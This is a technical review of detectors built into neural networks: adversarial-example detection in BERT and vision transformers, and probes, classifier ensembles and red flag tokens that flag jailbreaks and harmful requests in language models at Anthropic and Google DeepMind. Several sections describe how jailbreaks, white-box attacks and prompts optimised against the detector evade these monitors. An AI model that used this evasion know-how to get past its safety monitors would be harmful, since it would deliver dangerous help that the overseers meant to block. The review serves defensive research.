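| None | 86.2 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 92.3 |
| TextFooler | 16.9 | 39.8 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| PWWS | 34.2 | 54.3 | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| Genetic | 21.3 | 38.7 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

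ADFAR was not trained on PWWS or Genetic attacks, but it defended about as well against them as against TextFooler. All three attacks replace words with similar words, so this is a fairly weak test of generalisation.

The developers tested detection alone on 500 normal and 500 attacked sentences from each collection. On MR, 90.1% of the flagged sentences were attacks (the precision), and the detector flagged 84.0% of the attacks (the recall). On SST-2, precision was 88.0% and recall was 90.0%. With equal numbers of normal and attacked sentences, these figures imply false alarm rates of about 9% and 12%. If only ten of 1,000 sentences were attacks, the MR detector would flag about eight of them along with about 91 normal sentences. That would be too many normal sentences to reject, but rewording them usually does little harm.

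The developers compared their detector with DISP, an earlier defence that uses two extra language models to find and repair altered words. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The results list an F1 of 13.2 for DISP on MR, which cannot be right. Its precision of 68.0% and recall of 92.0% give

$$\frac{2 \times 68.0 \times 92.0}{68.0 + 92.0} = 78.2 .$$

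ADFAR's 86.9 is still better, but by 9 points rather than 74. The SST-2 figures for DISP are also inconsistent. A precision of 39.5% and a recall of 94.2% give an F1 of 55.7, but the listed value is 72.9. A precision of 59.5% would produce the listed value, so one digit of the precision is probably wrong.

Even with the right numbers, the comparison is weak evidence about joint training. DISP looks for altered words, and the developers counted a sentence as flagged if DISP flagged any word in it. With a false alarm rate of 1% per word, this rule would flag about 18% of normal 20-word sentences.

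### What the detector contributes to ADFAR

The developers also tested ADFAR by adding its components one at a time. On MR, under the TextFooler attack, adversarial training alone raised BERT's accuracy from 16.9% to 34.6%. Rewording every input raised it to 72.8%, with 85.0% on clean text. Adding the detector, so that only flagged sentences were reworded, lowered accuracy under attack to 66.0% but raised accuracy on clean text to 86.6%.

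The detector therefore made the system worse under attack, by 6.8 points, and better on clean text, by 1.6 points. The likely reason for the loss is that attacks the detector misses now skip the rewording. If a share $a$ of all inputs are attacks, adding the detector gives more correct answers overall when

$$1.6\,(1-a) > 6.8\,a ,$$

which means when $a$ is below about 19%. The same calculation for SST-2 gives about 16%. Most systems receive far fewer attacks than that, so the detector is worth having, but mainly because it spares normal text from a defence that slightly damages it.

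The developers did not test the same detection head on a BERT model that was frozen during detection training, so it is unclear how much the head gained from changing BERT's representations, or whether the shared training caused the small loss of clean accuracy on SST-2.

In a 2022 follow-up involving some of the same researchers, Wang and colleagues built a general detector for attacks absent from its training data, including ones that change single characters or whole sentences. They then required attackers to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's anomaly score for the sentence low. Existing attacks succeeded far less often under this constraint. This is a harder test than catching attackers who ignore the detector, but it shows only that these search methods rarely found an undetected attack, and many such attacks may still exist.

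### A linear layer on a fixed vision transformer

Wu and colleagues built Protego, a probe for images that consists of a single linear layer. Its input is the encoder's output for the first position. They trained it on features of clean and attacked ImageNet images.

They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

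| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.9976 | 0.9671 | 1 |
| FGSM (one step) | 1 | 0.9971 | 1 |
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 0.9895 | 0.9245 | 0.9997 |
| CW (Carlini and Wagner's attack) | 0.9791 | 0.9552 | 0.9988 |
| MIM (iterative, with momentum) | 0.9912 | 0.9812 | 0.9897 |
| Patch-fool (alters one patch) | 0.9942 | 0.9311 | 0.9502 |

According to the paper's abstract, every score is above 0.95, but two scores on ViT-B/32 are lower, 0.9245 for BIM and 0.9311 for Patch-fool. Averaged over the three models, the score for each attack is above 0.95. The probe did much better than the only baseline in the table, a method based on distances between neighbouring examples, which scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

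On ViT-B/32, the two attacks with low detection scores, BIM and Patch-fool, also changed the images least in L2 distance. The BIM changes were about a seventh of the size of the PGD changes, and the Patch-fool changes were far smaller still. PGD could change each colour value by up to 0.0625, twice the usual limit in CIFAR-10 tests. The near-perfect scores therefore come mostly from fairly large perturbations, and an attack that makes smaller changes might be harder to detect. The link between smaller changes and lower scores is weaker on the other two models.

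It is also unclear which version of the features produced the scores in the table. One version subtracts the features of a clean image from those of its attacked copy. The paper lists this subtraction as a limitation because it often cannot be applied, and a deployed detector never has the clean original of a suspicious image. If the reported scores depend on the subtraction, they are little evidence of how well the method would work in practice. The other version trains on the clean and attacked features separately, which would avoid the problem.

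AUC also doesn't specify a detection threshold. Two probes with an AUC of 0.99 can have quite different miss rates at a false alarm rate of, say, 0.1%, and that miss rate matters more to an operator than the AUC. Misses are serious here because the probe doesn't make the classifier more robust. ViT-B/16 still classifies only about 4% of PGD-attacked images correctly, so nearly every attack the probe misses also produces a wrong label.

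A probe is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't transfer well to other models. Other signals inside a transformer, such as its attention patterns, may also be useful for detection.

### From altered images to harmful requests

Probes have become most important in large language models, where the goal is to detect harmful use. The typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give dangerous help it would normally refuse. The attacker can write anything, so no size limit applies. Protego detects signs of tampering, while a misuse probe should flag a harmful request whether or not it is disguised.

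Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, preferred not to train the main model for this task. Their 2025 paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, lists three drawbacks of joint training: possible side effects on the model's performance, less freedom to patch the model, and a more complicated training process. These drawbacks matter much more for a general assistant than for an 11-class radio classifier.

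Researchers have tested both probes and a copy of the model's last layer that branches off and learns to classify prompts. The original layer stays in place, so the model's answers do not change. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues had attached a larger detector branch to image networks.

The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The test set included ways of disguising requests that were not in the training data, and prompts from people who had tried to break other safeguards. A full copy of the model, retrained as a classifier, did best. Retraining only the last layer came close, and retraining more layers, up to 16, was not clearly better. The better linear probes ranked between the second- and third-smallest of the separate classifiers.

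The retrained layers had a noticeably higher loss on validation data than fully trained models that performed equally well in the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model's features generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a defender who chooses between detectors by validation loss could pick the wrong one.

### Which layers to read

A language model offers a probe thousands of vectors per input, one for every token (a word or word fragment) in every layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the activations $\phi_t^{(1)},\dots,\phi_t^{(L)}$ of all $L$ layers at token $t$ into one long vector and apply a single linear function:

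$$z_t = w^{\top}\big[\phi_t^{(1)};\dots;\phi_t^{(L)}\big] + b .$$

A positive $z_t$ means the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. The probe was trained on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information. When it read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, also combine layers, but their probe first summarises the tokens within each layer. They tried three versions of the probe on a fixed Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Pooling takes an average or maximum, a scoring gate learns a weight for each token and layer, and the most elaborate version runs its own small self-attention operation. The table gives F1 scores on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled for toxicity,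 and on WildGuardMix, a larger set of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Detector | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| Best separate classifier compared | 82.2 | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The three probes ranked in the same order on two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Learning which activations to read clearly helps, but the self-attention probe has hundreds of times as many parameters as the gate, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

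To find out where the signal lies, Meyoyan and Del Corro examined the gate's weights. For toxic prompts that the probe classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28, with no single layer dominating. They take this as evidence that safety information is distributed over many layers. But the gate itself forces much of this spread. It computes each weight from a score

$$s_i = \tanh(w^{\top}x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} ,$$

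and $\tanh$ keeps every score between −1 and 1. With 29 layer summaries (28 layers and the initial embedding), the largest possible weight for one layer is $e/(e+28e^{-1})$, or about 21%. The gate could not have relied on one layer even if that layer had held all the information. The drop in performance that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured when they removed layers is better evidence for the same conclusion.

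### Which tokens to read

The choice of tokens matters most in long inputs. A harmful passage of 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt contributes only 0.5% of an average over the prompt. In the 2025 Anthropic tests, the probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. The scoring gate has a milder form of the same problem, because its bounded scores limit any one token in a 500-token prompt to about 1.5% of the weight.

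Taking the maximum score over all tokens avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless input of 100,000 tokens would trigger an alarm about one time in ten.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with isolated spikes by averaging the score over the last 16 tokens:

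$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} .$$

At run time, the probes use a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which is simpler to compute. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

They also had to change the training loss, because the probe must score text while the model is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous. A standard loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the loss at each token by a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the token's score. A token with a score of −4 then counts about 1,100 times less than one with a score of 3 in the same exchange, so the probe can score a harmless opening as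 harmless with almost no penalty. Confident false alarms get a large weight, which suits a system where one alarm stops the answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the problem of length more directly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like legitimate security work. Training on long inputs was expensive, so they looked for probes that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. Existing designs could not do this. Even attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

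Their MultiMax probe passes each token's activation through a small network to get a vector $y_j$, scores it in several ways, and keeps only the highest score of each kind:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \big(v_h^{\top} y_j\big) .$$

Here $v_h$ is a learned vector and $H$ is the number of scores per token. A harmful passage keeps its full effect however much harmless text surrounds it. MultiMax generalised better to long inputs than averaging did. The main comparison, though, used a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

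The two companies arrived at similar solutions. Both average probe scores over a short stretch of text, which suppresses isolated spikes, and then act on the highest average, so that the rest of the text doesn't dilute a high-scoring stretch. They differ in the layers they use. The Gemini probes use one layer from the middle of the model, and it would be useful to know whether adding more layers would improve them.

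### How probes compare with separate classifiers

To compare detectors fairly, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. At that setting, the probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions. A detector can match the others' refusal rate on general conversation and still raise more false alarms for chemists and biologists, who are most likely to ask questions that resemble dangerous ones.

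The probe also had the advantage of reading activations from Sonnet 4, which is larger than Haiku 4.5, so the result doesn't mean that activations are a better source than text for models of the same size. In the 2025 tests, a fully retrained copy of the protected model clearly beat every probe.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for Gemini with language models prompted to classify each request. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and better than the smaller Flash Lite. Prompted models are a weaker baseline than a model trained for the task. The study's error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so the ranking might change for an operator who cared more about missed attacks.

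### Why more independent errors help

A probe and a separate classifier do not have to compete, because a system can average their scores. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose that for attacked inputs the two scores vary with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and have correlation $\rho$. Their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} .$$

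If attack scores followed a bell curve with a mean $2\sigma$ above the threshold, one detector would miss 2.3% of attacks. Averaging two detectors with a correlation of 0.8 would lower this to about 1.8%, and averaging two uncorrelated detectors would lower it to 0.2%. Averaging also makes benign scores vary less, so false alarms become rarer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of the two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of all the pairs, well below that of either alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped only modestly, even though the second is a far larger network than the probe.

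The correlation alone is weak evidence, since rankings can agree because some attempts are more harmful than others, or differ because one detector is noisy. The improvement from averaging is more convincing. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the results slightly too favourable, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

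A plausible explanation is that the two detectors have different inputs. A separate classifier has to decode a disguised request on its own. The probe reads the activations of the protected model, which must decode the request to some extent in order to answer it. The probe may therefore detect a disguised request that the classifier misses.

The complete system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs the probe on every exchange. When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the system's false alarm rate was probably no higher than 0.05%.

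People paid to break the system found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all the target questions. They found weaknesses at a lower rate than in three earlier versions, but this comparison doesn't show how much the probe contributed, because other parts of the system changed too. A general method may still exist, since experts outside the paid programme had found one for the previous version when the paid participants had not.

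For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues instead use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and use a language model only for cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of cases, the combination had lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

In both arrangements, an input that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the second model, so the second model can't catch the probe's mistake. Averaging both scores for every input would avoid this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned of this weakness in 2025, and noted that a probe might be easier to fool than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. The independence between the two detectors' errors, measured on old jailbreaks, may not last once attackers look for inputs that fool both.

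Probes also get worse on unfamiliar kinds of input, even when no one is trying to evade them. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's tests, the self-attention probe's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 84.5 to 72.9 when it was trained on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat, and the pooling probe's fell from 73.5 to 53.3. They warn that probes may fail silently on new types of harm. Kramár and colleagues found that probes for Gemini needed more varied training data as well as a better design. Google has since deployed misuse probes, but the researchers report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

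## Detection as an extra class or an extra vocabulary token

Instead of adding a probe with a separate output, a defender can add "attack" to the model's existing set of possible outputs. This means adding a class to an image classifier or a token to a language model's vocabulary.

### The extra class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, started with a statistical test that compared batches of inputs with the training data. It usually needed about 50 attacked inputs to detect a difference, and it could not identify which inputs in a mixed batch were attacks. To get a verdict on each input, they added a class to the classifier itself. For a network with $N$ classes, the procedure has four steps:

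1. Train a base network on the original data.
2. Attack the base network, starting from its own training examples.
3. Label every attacked copy $N+1$, whatever the original showed.
4. Train a new network on the original and attacked examples together.

A third of each training batch was attacked examples. These were fixed in advance, so the new network never trained on attacks aimed at itself. AiTViT, by contrast, generates new attacks for every training batch.

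### How an extra class competes with the others

Softmax computes the probability of class $k$ from all of the network's scores, $z_1,\dots,z_{N+1}$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N+1} e^{z_j}} .$$

Suppose a network with two classes gives "panda" a score of 4 and "gibbon" a score of 2, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the network also has an "attack" class with a score of 5, that class gets 71%, and "panda" drops to 26%. A separate binary output would leave the original probabilities unchanged, so the network could report both a 71% chance of an attack and an 88% chance that the picture shows a panda.

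This competition can help an attacker. If a perturbation raises the "gibbon" score to 10 and the other scores stay the same, the probability of "attack" falls from 71% to under 1%. An attack that makes the network very confident in a wrong label can therefore suppress the flag without targeting it. With a separate output, the attacker would have to lower the detection score itself.

Training a network to put attacked inputs in the extra class $N+1$ also lowers its score for the correct class. Adversarial training would raise the "panda" score for an attacked picture of a panda, but with the label $N+1$, any probability assigned to "panda" counts as an error. AiTViT can train one token to detect the attack and the other to predict the correct modulation, while a network with an extra class has to give a single answer. A defender could ignore the extra class and use the class with the next-highest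 score, but the network isn't trained to make that class correct for attacked inputs.

### Results of the 2017 design

Grosse and colleagues tested the design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They computed two attacks on the new network, the one-step fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which changes a limited number of influential pixels. The table gives the results in percent, with size limits for pixel values from 0 to 1.

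| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Correct label | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One-step, limit 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.78 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | JSMA | 0.02 | 83.76 | 16.22 |
| JSMA | One-step, limit 0.1 | 2.04 | 77.16 | 20.8 |
| JSMA | One-step, limit 0.4 | 0.22 | 98.45 | 1.33 |
| One-step | JSMA | 0 | 9.63 | 90.37 |

The near-perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, partly because a limit of 0.2 is more than six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The one-step attack is also designed only to move the network's prediction away from the correct digit, and the "attack" class serves that purpose as well as any wrong digit. The JSMA attacks were aimed at a particular wrong digit, which may partly explain why the network missed more of them.

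The most worrying result is in the last row, where a network trained on one-step attacks missed nine out of ten JSMA attacks. Grosse and colleagues suggest that one-step examples may lie well away from the benign data, while JSMA examples lie between the benign classes. If so, a network can learn to recognise one-step examples without learning anything useful about JSMA examples.

Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the false alarm rate was about 0.5%. Some of the false alarms may have been useful, because after training on JSMA, the network flagged many digits that it would otherwise have misclassified.

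The design did worse on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that the network classifies as malicious or harmless. The extra class gave almost no protection against one-step attacks. JSMA still succeeded, although it had to change up to 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3.

A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), questioned whether the design would scale, since the networks tested were small and had few classes. It also noted that the defender needs examples of an attack before training a detector for it. Carlini and Wagner found that the extra class could catch a stronger attack on digits if the network was trained on examples of that attack. The network flagged 98.5% of new examples aimed at the base network and classified about half of the rest correctly. But they defeated the design by attacking the new network directly. Researchers have since returned to the reject class in certified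 training, which aims for mathematical guarantees.

### A red flag in the vocabulary

A language model solves a classification problem each time it generates a token. It computes an internal vector for the text so far, uses it to score each vocabulary item, and applies softmax to the scores. Adding a token to the vocabulary therefore adds a class, which the model can output at any point in its answer.

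Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, train a model to produce an extra vocabulary token, the red flag token, when it is writing something harmful or is about to. Standard safety training teaches a model to refuse instead of giving harmful answers. They argue that this large change in behaviour is brittle and can make the model worse at useful tasks. Training a model to produce a red flag token changes its behaviour much less, because the rest of the answer can stay the same.

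The token is closely related to the probes described earlier, since its score amounts to a linear detection head on the last layer. Unlike with the probes, training also changes the model through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and the token can become part of the text, where it can influence everything the model writes next.

### Three losses and a random position

Training uses harmful requests $\hat x$ with harmful answers $\hat y$, and benign requests $x$ with ordinary answers $y$. For each harmful answer, the training procedure picks a random position $i$ and inserts the flag $F$ there. The loss has three terms:

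$$L = 3\,L_{\text{flag}} + L_{\text{after}} + 8\,L_{\text{benign}} .$$

The first term teaches detection:

$$L_{\text{flag}} = -\log \pi_\theta(F \mid \hat x, \hat y_{<i}) .$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\hat y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the flag. The term is small when the model gives the flag a high probability at that position. The published settings list a cutoff of 0.15 for this term. If training ignores the term below that value, as the name suggests, the term stops pushing the flag's probability up once it reaches about 86%.

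The second term compares the model with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the original:

$$L_{\text{after}} = D\big[\pi_\theta(\hat y_{\ge i} \mid \hat x, \hat y_{<i}, F),\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y_{\ge i} \mid \hat x, \hat y_{<i})\big] .$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. This term trains the model to continue after the flag as the original model would have continued without it, even when that continuation is harmful. This keeps the flag from becoming a new kind of refusal, and a false alarm need not spoil a good answer. The flag only signals a detection, so a separate mechanism has to act on it.

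The third term makes the same comparison on benign conversations:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = D\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x),\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] .$$

It preserves the model's ordinary abilities. It should also discourage false alarms, because the original model almost never produces the new token. Its large weight fits the aim of changing the model as little as possible.

The random position is meant to teach the model to recognise harm throughout an answer instead of making a single decision at the start. The positions are biased towards the beginning, where a flag is most useful. An earlier design, Self-Guard (2024), adds its "harmful" or "harmless" tag after the model has written the whole answer.

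### Setting the strictness

The operator can monitor the flag's probability and act when it exceeds a threshold, even if the flag is not the model's most likely next token. Xhonneux and colleagues used thresholds of 0.001 for two of their models and 0.01 for the third.

Adding a constant $b$ to the flag's score, called a logit bias, also adjusts strictness. It multiplies the odds of the flag by $e^b$, so a bias of about 6.9 raises a probability of 0.001 to one half, and a bias of about 4.6 does the same for 0.01. Unlike a threshold, which leaves the text unchanged, a positive bias makes the model more likely to write the flag into its answer.

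The flag's probability still depends on the scores of the other vocabulary items. If the flag has a score of 3, the most likely next word has a score of 8, and no other item comes close, the flag's probability is about 0.7%, which is above a threshold of 0.001. If the most likely word instead has a score of 12, the flag's probability is about 0.01%, which is below the threshold. The flag may therefore be harder to detect in the middle of a predictable phrase. Using the flag's highest probability anywhere in the answer reduces this problem but, as with probes, causes more false alarms on long texts.

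### How well the flag worked

Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5, three open models that could already follow instructions and refuse some requests. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection with separate training and test sets. The baselines were the original models, a flag at a fixed position, and CAT, a form of adversarial training that perturbs a language model's internal vectors.

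An attack counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged that the model had refused or if the flag's probability exceeded the threshold. Like AiTViT's success rate, this score combines two kinds of protection, here refusal and detection. The original models can only refuse, so their scores help to separate the two.

The results depended on how much access the attacker had:

- **Grey-box attacks.** These use extra control over how a service generates its answers but leave the model itself alone. The flag stopped nearly all of them on all three models, including many that the original models had not refused.
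- **A white-box attack that disables refusals.** The flag still worked on Llama, but the attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi.
- **A white-box attack that alters the vectors for the input text.** It extracted coherent harmful answers from Mistral. The result for Llama is hard to interpret, because the attacked model often failed to write coherent text.

Scores on utility benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models. On Llama, where all the defences had similar utility, CAT did clearly worse than the flag against one of the grey-box attacks and against the attack on refusals.

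The fixed-position flag did about as well as the random one in these tests, and only slightly worse against the attack on input vectors. The random position mattered much more when the attacker could fine-tune Llama through the provider's service. In that test, the provider trained the flag in a separate adapter and added the adapter after the attacker had finished. The model could still flag harmful answers with a random position, but with a fixed one the provider had to accept many more false alarms on harmless prompts to catch the same share of attacks.

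Adding the flag adapter did little harm to legitimate fine-tuning. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised Llama's score from 24.1% to 61.0% without the adapter. The score after training was 62.2% with the adapter and 59.4% when the researchers applied it twice.

They also tested whether the flag works late in a conversation, although the training data contained only single exchanges. They added harmful requests to 50 benign chats of different lengths and found no decline in the flag's probability as the text grew to about 2,000 tokens. The result is encouraging, but 2,000 tokens is short by current standards, and long inputs caused problems for several of the probes described earlier.

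### Who reads the flag

Xhonneux and colleagues designed the flag for models that people use through a website or an API. The provider runs the model, sees the flag's probability, and can stop the answer before it reaches the user. Someone who runs a private copy can ignore the flag or delete it from the vocabulary. The researchers therefore exclude attackers who hold the weights from the main threat model and treat the white-box tests as a worst case.

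A classifier is different because the operator who runs it also wants to know about the attack. In AiTViT's scenario, the eavesdropper reads the flag and the attacker only sends a signal. Even with a perfect copy of the network, the attacker cannot switch off the eavesdropper's detector. The attacker can use the copy only to design a perturbation that the detector will miss, so it is reasonable to expect the detector to resist white-box attacks.

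The same situation can arise with language models, and the exclusion does not cover it. A company might host an open model with a red flag token. An attacker could download the weights, use them to search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer with a low flag probability, and send that prompt to the company's service. The company would still be reading the flag, so the flag's robustness would matter. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test prompts optimised with access to the weights, on the grounds that such attacks could not break even the original Llama model. The near-perfect results against grey-box attacks are therefore little evidence of how well the flag would work against an attacker who writes prompts to avoid it.

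### Letting the model act on its own flag

Since the flag is part of the text, the model can also respond to it. In the latest version of their paper, Xhonneux and colleagues show that examples in the prompt are enough to teach a model to stop and reason after producing a flag. It can then abandon a harmful answer, or continue if the flag was a mistake. The flag also works in languages a model does not officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3.

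Jain and colleagues proposed refusal tokens in 2024. These tokens also steer the answer, but they come at its start and mark the decision to refuse. An operator can change their probability to make refusals more or less common without retraining the model.

Later work trains the model to react. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, add a special token that prompts a model to review what it has written and recover from harmful output. Their measure of harmful output fell from 13.8% to 4.1%. The token also improved safety under an adaptive attack designed for it, which the red flag experiments did not test.

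*Beyond Safe Data* starts earlier, in pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. The method regularly inserts short comments into the training text on the safety of the preceding passage, so the model learns to write such comments itself. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this improved classification of unsafe text and made attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, less successful. The model writes its verdict in ordinary sentences, so it needs no reserved token, but an operator would have to interpret those sentences instead of reading a single probability.

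## What a built-in detector costs to run and to train

The main practical argument for a built-in detector is that running one network should take less compute than running two. This is mostly true, but published comparisons often exaggerate the saving by using an unusually slow separate detector. They also tend to leave out the resources needed for training and maintenance.

### What the detection token adds

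AiTViT's detection token and detection head have 4,322 parameters, which take up only about 17 kilobytes. They add more computation than their parameter count suggests, because the token passes through every layer as an extra position in the sequence. In a network the size of the ATARD transformer, which has the same width and depth as AiTViT, this takes about 790,000 multiplications per signal, not counting attention. The head takes only 4,160, so attaching it to the CLS token instead would add less than a hundredth as much computation.

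The token's share of the total depends on the number of patches. With $N_0$ patches, the attention matrix grows from $(N_0+1)^2$ to $(N_0+2)^2$ entries. Zhang and colleagues do not give $N_0$, so this table assumes two possible values:

| Assumed patches | Attention entries without the token | Attention entries with it | Growth in attention entries | Growth in other per-position work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
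| 4 | 25 | 36 | 44% | 20% |
| 97 | 9,604 | 9,801 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With only a few patches, the token would add about a fifth to the network's computation. But a graphics card processes positions in parallel, so the running time may increase by much less.

### What AiTViT's timings show

Zhang and colleagues timed AiTViT and its competitors on 1,000 signals, using a desktop graphics card:

| System | Detects attacks | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
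|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | No | 0.21 | 1,678 |
| AiTViT | Yes | 0.21 | 1,568 |
| Neural rejection | Yes | 2.43 | 1,339 |
| ATARD (distilled) | No | 0.09 | 1,571 |

AiTViT's token added no measurable time, although rounding could hide a difference of nearly 5%. AiTViT was about twelve times as fast as neural rejection, but that comparison is weak evidence on whether one network needs less compute than two.

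Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, describe how neural rejection works. A convolutional network classifies the signal, and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) takes the network's last-layer features $f$ and computes a score for each modulation:

$$S(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \|f-f_i\|^2} + b .$$

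The $f_i$ are stored features of training signals, $y_i$ marks whether each signal belongs to that modulation, and $\alpha_i$, $\gamma$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The system rejects an input signal if no modulation scores above a threshold. The machine was fitted on 10,000 signals, so each of the 11 sums could have thousands of terms.

Neural rejection reuses the classifier's features, as a probe does. Its slowness probably comes from the support vector machine or the software that runs it, though the published timings do not separate that stage from the classifier.

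A fairer comparison would pair the classifier with a second small transformer. Judging by the timings above, two plain vision transformers run one after the other would take 0.42 seconds, twice as long as AiTViT. A smaller detector, the size of the distilled ATARD model, would cut the total to 0.30 seconds, and two networks of that size would take 0.18 seconds, less than AiTViT. Making networks smaller may therefore save more time than using one network for both tasks, though nobody has shown that such a small network can detect these attacks as well as AiTViT does.

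AiTViT used 110 MB less memory than the plain transformer, but adding parameters cannot reduce memory use. The weights of a network this size take up only about 3 MB, so nearly all the reported memory must be software and working data. The difference probably comes from how the researchers ran or measured the programs. Neural rejection used the least memory of all, despite its two components. A test on a low-power radio device would be more useful, since AiTViT is meant for that kind of hardware.

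### Why flagged text costs more

ADFAR, the defence for BERT that rewords suspicious sentences, has a similar cost profile. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, measured the average time per film-review sentence:

| System | Parameters (millions) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 110 | 15.7 |
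| ADFAR | 110 | 18.1 |
| SAFER | 110 | 27.6 |
| DISP | 330 | 38.9 |

SAFER averages BERT's answers over several reworded copies of a sentence. DISP uses two extra language models, which triple the number of parameters.

ADFAR's detection head is tiny, but BERT has to process every flagged sentence again after the rewording. If the detector flags a share $q$ of sentences, the average time is at least

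$$15.7\,(1+q)\ \text{ms}.$$

The detector wrongly flags about 9% of normal sentences in these reviews, which would add 1.4 ms to the average time per sentence even without attacks. If half the sentences were attacks, the detector would flag about 47% of all sentences, and the average would rise to at least 23 ms. The published average of 18.1 ms is well below that, so Bao and colleagues probably timed mostly normal sentences. An attacker could also double the system's workload by sending only text that the detector flags.

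DISP is a compute-heavy baseline because it repairs words as well as detecting attacks. Adding a single BERT just for detection would bring the total to 220 million parameters and about 31 ms. If both models ran in parallel on separate hardware, the user would wait hardly longer than for BERT alone, so a built-in detector would mainly save hardware rather than time.

### Guarding a language model

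Savings can be much larger for language models, because a separate guard is often a large model itself. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured the cost of guarding Llama-3.2-3B with their probes and with separate models:

| System | Time per prompt (ms) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 | 6.5 |
| With scoring gate | 30.9 | 6.7 |
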